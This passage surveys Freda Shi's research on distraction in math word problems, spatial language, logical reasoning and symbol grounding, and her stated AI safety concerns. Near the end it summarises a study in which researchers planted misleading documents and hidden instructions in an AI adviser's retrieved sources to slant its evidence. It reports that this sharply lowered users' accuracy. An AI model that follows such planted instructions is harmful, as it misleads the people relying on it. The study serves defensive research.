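The macro figure is less catastrophic than it sounds because the measure is very strict. A model with a 95% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, would solve all 40 variants of a problem with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. To solve every variant of half the problems, it would need a 98.3% chance on each variant. At Codex's 72.4%, the same calculation gives about 0.00025%. The real figure was much higher because Codex's mistakes clustered, with some problems staying easy whatever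 sentence was added and others often defeating it. If Codex solved every variant of six problems, it still solved about 71% of the variants of the other 94.

Macro accuracy also tends to fall as a test includes more variants per problem. With only off-topic sentences as distractions, Codex's macro accuracy was higher, at 33.0%, partly because these distractions were milder and partly because there were fewer of them. The measure suits a user who needs the same answer every time, but it is poor for comparing tests of different sizes.

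The team tried several remedies. In one, they added an instruction that ended "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." In another, they put an irrelevant sentence in the solved example that Codex saw before each problem. They also tried self-consistency with 20 samples, and least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks a problem into smaller questions.

| Method, with Codex | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
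|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| with an irrelevant sentence in the example | 76.8 | 14.0 |
| with the instruction | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| with self-consistency | 88.1 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| with self-consistency | 93.4 | 45.0 |

The instruction is worth including, since it adds only one sentence and changed scores on ordinary GSM8K problems by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Self-consistency helped much more but required generating 20 solutions instead of one. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the variants. As in the work on programs, the model could usually produce a correct answer, but choosing it was harder.

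Some errors came from using the irrelevant number, but others did not. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After the team added a sentence about her neighbour's shampoo, Codex multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96, leaving out the two-month interval although it had copied it into its solution. Micro accuracy was lowest, at 63.1%, when the added sentence was on the problem's topic, compared with 80.7% when it was off-topic.

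The study covered only Codex and GPT-3.5, on easy problems with sentences made from templates. The team also tried the instruction on football questions about longer passages, where irrelevant details occur naturally, but it raised Codex's scores by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

The comparison with the original 95.0% is also flawed, because that score was bound to be high. The researchers had chosen problems that at least one method could solve, and the same prompt scored 60.3% on a more ordinary GSM8K sample. A problem that Codex had barely solved might fail after any small change, even one that wasn't distracting. Adding harmless sentences as a control would have shown how much of the drop came from changing the problems at all.

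### Later work on distraction

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) includes such a control. Filler without digits made no measurable difference to accuracy. Filler with digits lowered it by 5.2 points under chain-of-thought prompting, and irrelevant clauses designed to look important lowered it by about twice as much. So distraction, rather than added length, probably caused most of the drop in accuracy that Shi and colleagues measured.

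In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues criticised GSM-IC for using short problems with a single distraction. They generated problems in which they could set the number of reasoning steps and irrelevant facts. On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant facts from one to fifteen cut Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

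A solution counts toward these scores only if every step is right, and accuracy on final answers stayed relatively high. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 equals 1, so the low scores may partly reflect an unfamiliar format. The downward trend is better evidence than the scores, because the format stayed the same as the distractions increased.

*Llama See, Llama Do*, by Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), offers a possible mechanism. The researchers found that language models give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, even one chosen at random. If "Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. The researchers traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching those heads off greatly weakened the effect.

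This could explain why a stray number turns up in a calculation, but it doesn't obviously explain why Codex didn't use the fact that Maria's soap lasts two months. The experiments used factual questions and fairly small models, and the probabilities often started very low, so a word could go from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and still rarely be the answer.

Researchers still use GSM-IC, for example to test a new training method in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026). Small models still have trouble with distractions. In *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on Bengali problems, those trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained distractions. They did better than ordinary models but wrote about five times as much text per problem.

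For larger models, the most useful recent evidence comes from *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026), which combines both of Shi's Google projects. It creates new versions of MGSM problems by changing names or numbers and adding irrelevant sentences like those in GSM-IC. It covers English, Chinese, French, Japanese and five African languages. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models tested solved.

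| Model | English, original | English, irrelevant sentence and new names | English, new numbers | English, irrelevant sentence and new numbers | Nine languages, original | Nine languages, irrelevant sentence and new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
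| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 80.6 | 70.3 |

In English, adding an irrelevant sentence with new names lowered these models' scores by 2 to 4 points, while Codex had lost more than 22 on GSM-IC. The two tests use different problems, so the comparison is rough, but that difference alone can't explain such a large improvement. Changing the numbers now lowers scores more than adding the sentence does. Results were weakest in Twi, a Ghanaian language, in which Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 77.8% of the original problems and GPT-5 solved 46.8%.

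One of the 2023 remedies may also no longer be useful. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary solved examples helped GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, solve problems containing irrelevant sentences, but adding irrelevant sentences to the examples made little further difference.

The table probably understates what the best systems can do, because the team ran all the models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have appeared since. Its scores, like micro accuracy, are averages over variants, so they don't show how often a model solves every version of the same problem, the measure on which Codex had done worst.

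## The Waterloo group and her stated concerns about AI safety

Shi's lab at Waterloo is called CompLING, which stands for Computation, Language, Intelligence, and Grounding. Its university web page lists three aims: connecting language with the world, building models that carry over to new languages and domains, and using computation to find and explain facts about language. Shi planned a group of four to eight graduate students and at most two postdoctoral researchers, with backgrounds in computer science, cognitive science, linguistics and the social sciences.

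She meets each student one-on-one for at least an hour a week, and the whole group meets about once a week to read papers and discuss ideas. New students get help finding a first topic, while experienced students can follow their own plans. She will also supervise work outside her interests if a student can convince her it matters. In January 2025 she had three undergraduate research assistants and was co-advising a student with Dan Brown, who works on computational creativity. Xiaoxi Luo, a master's student in the lab, studied data science at Peking University and also trained in Chinese linguistics.

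The group's research is wide-ranging. Shi's homepage lists 20 publications for 2026, seven of them papers for EMNLP, a major conference in natural language processing. The subjects include a language model trained on historical text, how the sounds of words relate to their meanings, machine translation for languages with very little data, and self-driving cars that obey traffic law. Much of this is joint work with other universities.

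In the abstract of a March 2025 lecture at the Vector Institute, Shi argued that linguistics can help diagnose and predict how AI models behave, particularly when they fail. Her two examples were spatial words and logical arguments.

### Whose left?

The meaning of "left" and "behind" depends on a frame of reference, the viewpoint a speaker uses to describe where things are. Suppose a photograph shows a car facing left, a woman facing right and a ball on the far side of the car. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. English speakers who don't name a viewpoint usually mean the camera's.

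Replacing the car with a second ball adds another problem, because a ball has no front of its own. In English, its front is the side nearer the viewer, and its left is the viewer's left. In Hausa, a West African language, the front is usually the far side. In Tamil, the front is the near side, but left and right are reversed.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested which conventions vision-language models follow. They rendered scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10 degrees, and asked nine models questions such as whether the ball was to the left of the car. Because models tend to say yes too often, the team also examined the probabilities behind the answers. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The error compares this value,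 $\hat p$, with an ideal curve:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_i-\frac{\cos\theta_i+1}{2}\right)^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the ball's position and the exact direction in the question. For "left", the ideal value is 1 when the ball is directly to the left, 0.5 when directly in front or behind, and 0 when directly to the right. Random answers gave an error of 46.3 (multiplied by 100).

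Six of the nine models followed the English convention for balls and used the camera's viewpoint when the question didn't specify one. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 when scored by the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 by the object's and 51.3 by the other person's. The other three models, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear pattern.

Naming a different viewpoint in the question hardly helped. GPT-4o answered 78.3% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint but averaged about 51% from the other two, which is close to guessing. Lee and colleagues suspected that the training data caused this, since people naturally describe online pictures from the viewer's side.

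GLaMM, a model trained to locate objects in images, had some spatial information that showed in its probabilities but not in its answers. From the camera's viewpoint it scored 47.2%, the same as a program that always answered yes would. But its error was 23.3, half that of random answers, so its probability of "yes" did vary with the ball's position.

The team also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. In Hausa, its error was 41.0 by the English convention and 53.0 by the one Hausa speakers usually prefer. In Tamil, the figures were 40.4 and 55.2. This is reasonable evidence that the model applied English conventions in other languages. However, Hausa speakers sometimes accept the English reading too, and the team translated the questions by machine. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be better at switching viewpoints.

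In a related project, *LingGym*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of a language's grammar. They took 19,612 examples from grammar books on 18 endangered or low-resource languages, removed a word from each, and asked models to choose the missing word from four options. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored 39.6% with only the sentence and 48.2% with word-by-word glosses. Adding the relevant passage from the grammar book raised this to 65.5%, and adding an English translation raised it to 81.2%. The last gain is the least impressive because the translation could give away the missing word. Chain-of-thought prompting, which was very useful in Shi's work on mathematics, brought no clear improvement. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, according to the University of Waterloo's *Freda Shi and colleagues win EMNLP 2025 Outstanding Paper Award* (2025).

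### The form of an argument

In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) tested whether models reason equally well from logically equivalent statements, such as "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book." Like the irrelevant sentences in Shi's Google project, the change in wording should not change the answer.

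If Jane isn't watching a show, either sentence implies that John is reading. Drawing that conclusion from the "if" sentence is called modus ponens. Reasoning in the other direction, from John not reading to Jane watching, is modus tollens. Wang and Shi also included fallacies, such as concluding that Jane isn't watching because John is reading, even though she could be watching while he reads. Plain, "may" and "must" versions of each argument gave them 24 logical forms. They filled each with 1,000 combinations of names and activities, producing 24,000 yes-or-no questions.

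Earlier studies had found that models do better on text to which they assign a high probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive word easy to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of the text's $N$ words or word pieces, given the ones before it. Lower perplexity went with better performance, but the correlation was only −0.09, whereas the logical form made a large difference. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the models and for people. The last three columns cover only valid arguments.

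| | All questions | Plain | "Must" | "May" | "Or" argument | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.4 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 87.4 | 96.3 | 87.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 74.5 | 55.4 | 84.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 83.1 | 74.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| People | 59.5 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 90.1 | 62.8 |

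The scores for Mixtral and Llama are the average probability they assigned to the correct answer. Those for Gemini and o1 are the percentage of 2,000 sampled questions they answered correctly, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The pattern within each row is more informative. Mixtral handled "or" arguments almost perfectly but failed nearly every modus tollens, which its overall score doesn't show.

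The weak correlation with perplexity calls for some caution because the questions all came from similar templates and had similar perplexities, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Wang and Shi partly addressed this by making a second set of questions with nonsense words, such as "balaring a montery". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but the differences between logical forms largely remained.

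The human scores come from 710 responses by adults fluent in English. Both people and models did best on modus ponens among the valid arguments. The models tended to answer "no" to questions with "must", but the researchers found no significant effect of "must" or "may" on people's accuracy. They concluded that psychologists should be careful about using language models as stand-ins for people.

That advice is sound, but this difference is not well established. People's scores followed the same order as the models', with "may" highest and "must" lowest, and 710 responses is only about 30 per logical form. A larger experiment might have found the effect in people too.

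Shi told the University of Waterloo in January 2025 that she wanted to explore whether language models could serve as models of the human mind. She said that how similar the two are was an open question, and that the field needed a new and rigorous way to measure the similarity. She also suggested simulating how languages evolve by letting artificial agents communicate, though she didn't expect this to give a fully reliable explanation.

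### Symbol grounding inside a network

Comparing answers can show that a model behaves like a person, but not what happens inside the model to produce that behavior. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for the connection between a word and the thing it refers to. Luo was one of three equal first authors. In the same January 2025 interview, Shi named her 2019 parser as her most significant contribution. That parser was trained with a reward for forming phrases that matched photographs, while the networks in the new study learned only to predict the next word.

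The researchers trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what is happening in the room. They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. So "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different to the network as "book" and "horse", and it had to learn any connection between a word's two numbers from how they were used.

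In one test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network should consider "book" a likely next word. If the note mentions a toy instead, "book" should become less likely. Wu and colleagues measured the difference for each word $v$ as

$$G(v)=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(v\mid\text{matching note})}{P(v\mid\text{mismatched note})}$$

If "book" had a probability of 0.20 after the matching note and 0.05 after the other (made-up numbers), the ratio would be 4 and its logarithm about 1.4. The team averaged this over 100 common nouns, each with ten contexts and 99 mismatched words.

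The difference grew during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It barely appeared in LSTMs, the older networks Shi used in her undergraduate work on trees. Early in training, the networks' memorising of which notes and spoken words often occur together accounted for much of the variation between words. Later it accounted for less, even as the difference kept growing, so the networks must have learned something more.

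The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, picking out those through which information flowed mainly from the object in the note to the point just before the spoken word. They found about seven of these "aggregate heads" for a typical test sentence in a 12-layer transformer, mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off raised surprisal, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves that probability. Switching off the same number of other heads left surprisal almost unchanged at 4.76.

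This is strong evidence that the heads cause the effect, because the researchers intervened on them instead of only observing a correlation. It is less clear whether the effect counts as grounding, because the experiment's "environment" is itself made of words. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the result could be seen as connecting symbols to one another.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. After 300,000 training steps, switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11. The effect was smaller relative to the control, but it shows that a similar mechanism can connect words to images. The team also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale vision-language model, but did not systematically test what they do.

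### Concerns about AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has published Shi's undated answer to the question of why she cares about "AI existential safety". She wrote that she was increasingly concerned about how little people understand large language and vision-language models, even as companies deploy models with human-level or superhuman language abilities. She asked how to interpret the models' behaviour, whether they process language as people do, whether people can still reliably recognise AI-generated content, and how to stop AI systems from misleading people. She did not estimate the danger or propose policies in her answer.

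She named three lines of work that address these questions. One compares how people and AI systems reason, as her study with Wang does. Another looks inside models for the representations that account for their behaviour, as in the work on symbol grounding. The third tries to make models more faithful by linking language to real-world knowledge and to images or other kinds of data. Wu and colleagues suggested that aggregate heads could help here by warning when a model is about to describe something that isn't in a picture, but they have not tested this.

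In the January 2025 interview, Shi advised students not to let the latest trends distract them from fundamental problems such as interpretability, which she said was "unlikely to be solved within the next few years". She added that researchers had already struggled with it in neural networks for more than a decade.

Her forecast looks right so far, though less than two years have passed. Interpretability has made real progress but is still far from explaining a commercial model. In the version of their paper for a 2026 conference, Wu and colleagues traced one mechanism through a small, 12-layer network and confirmed it by experiment, but they described finding and testing such heads systematically in full-scale models as an open challenge. Large models have far more parts to search, and they may store information about an object in unexpected places.

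Two other studies deal more directly with the people who use these systems. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when someone deliberately manipulates an AI adviser to mislead its user. The researchers planted misleading documents among those the adviser looked up to answer questions, and added hidden instructions to slant the evidence. They then compared people who used the adviser themselves with AI agents that made decisions on a person's behalf.

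In *The Illusion of Choice*, the manipulation lowered people's decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and agents' by up to 28. Even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated condition recognised what had happened, and this overstates their ability to detect it, because 30% of people also reported manipulation when there was none. Agents were more willing than people to correct a first decision after seeing new evidence (93% compared with 40%), but their false-alarm rate was 48%. The study used an artificial decision task with known correct answers, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory remains uncertain.

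The other study concerned agents that may reveal their users' secrets. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated work meeting or family discussion. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know. The agent had access to all of it, only the non-sensitive part, or none. It either asked for approval of every message, asked only when a detector found sensitive information, or sent everything without asking.

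People were most worried and least trusting when the agent had access to everything. They worried less and trusted it more if it asked for approval only when the detector raised an alarm. This also made them feel more in control than approving every message did, even though it gave them less actual control. The researchers suggested that constant requests are tiring and shift the burden onto the user.

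They also reported that 68% of people in the selective-approval group correctly identified leaks, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. Each group had only about 150 people, so the six-point difference between selective and full approval could easily be due to chance.

The detector is a bigger problem for the design. Across 2,250 messages, it raised only three false alarms but missed 61 disclosures, or about one in six. Under selective approval, the agent sends those messages without asking. Zhang and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their analysis without the participants affected by detector errors, so the errors don't explain why people felt more in control. But a user could feel safer while the agent still revealed some of the information they had asked it to keep private.
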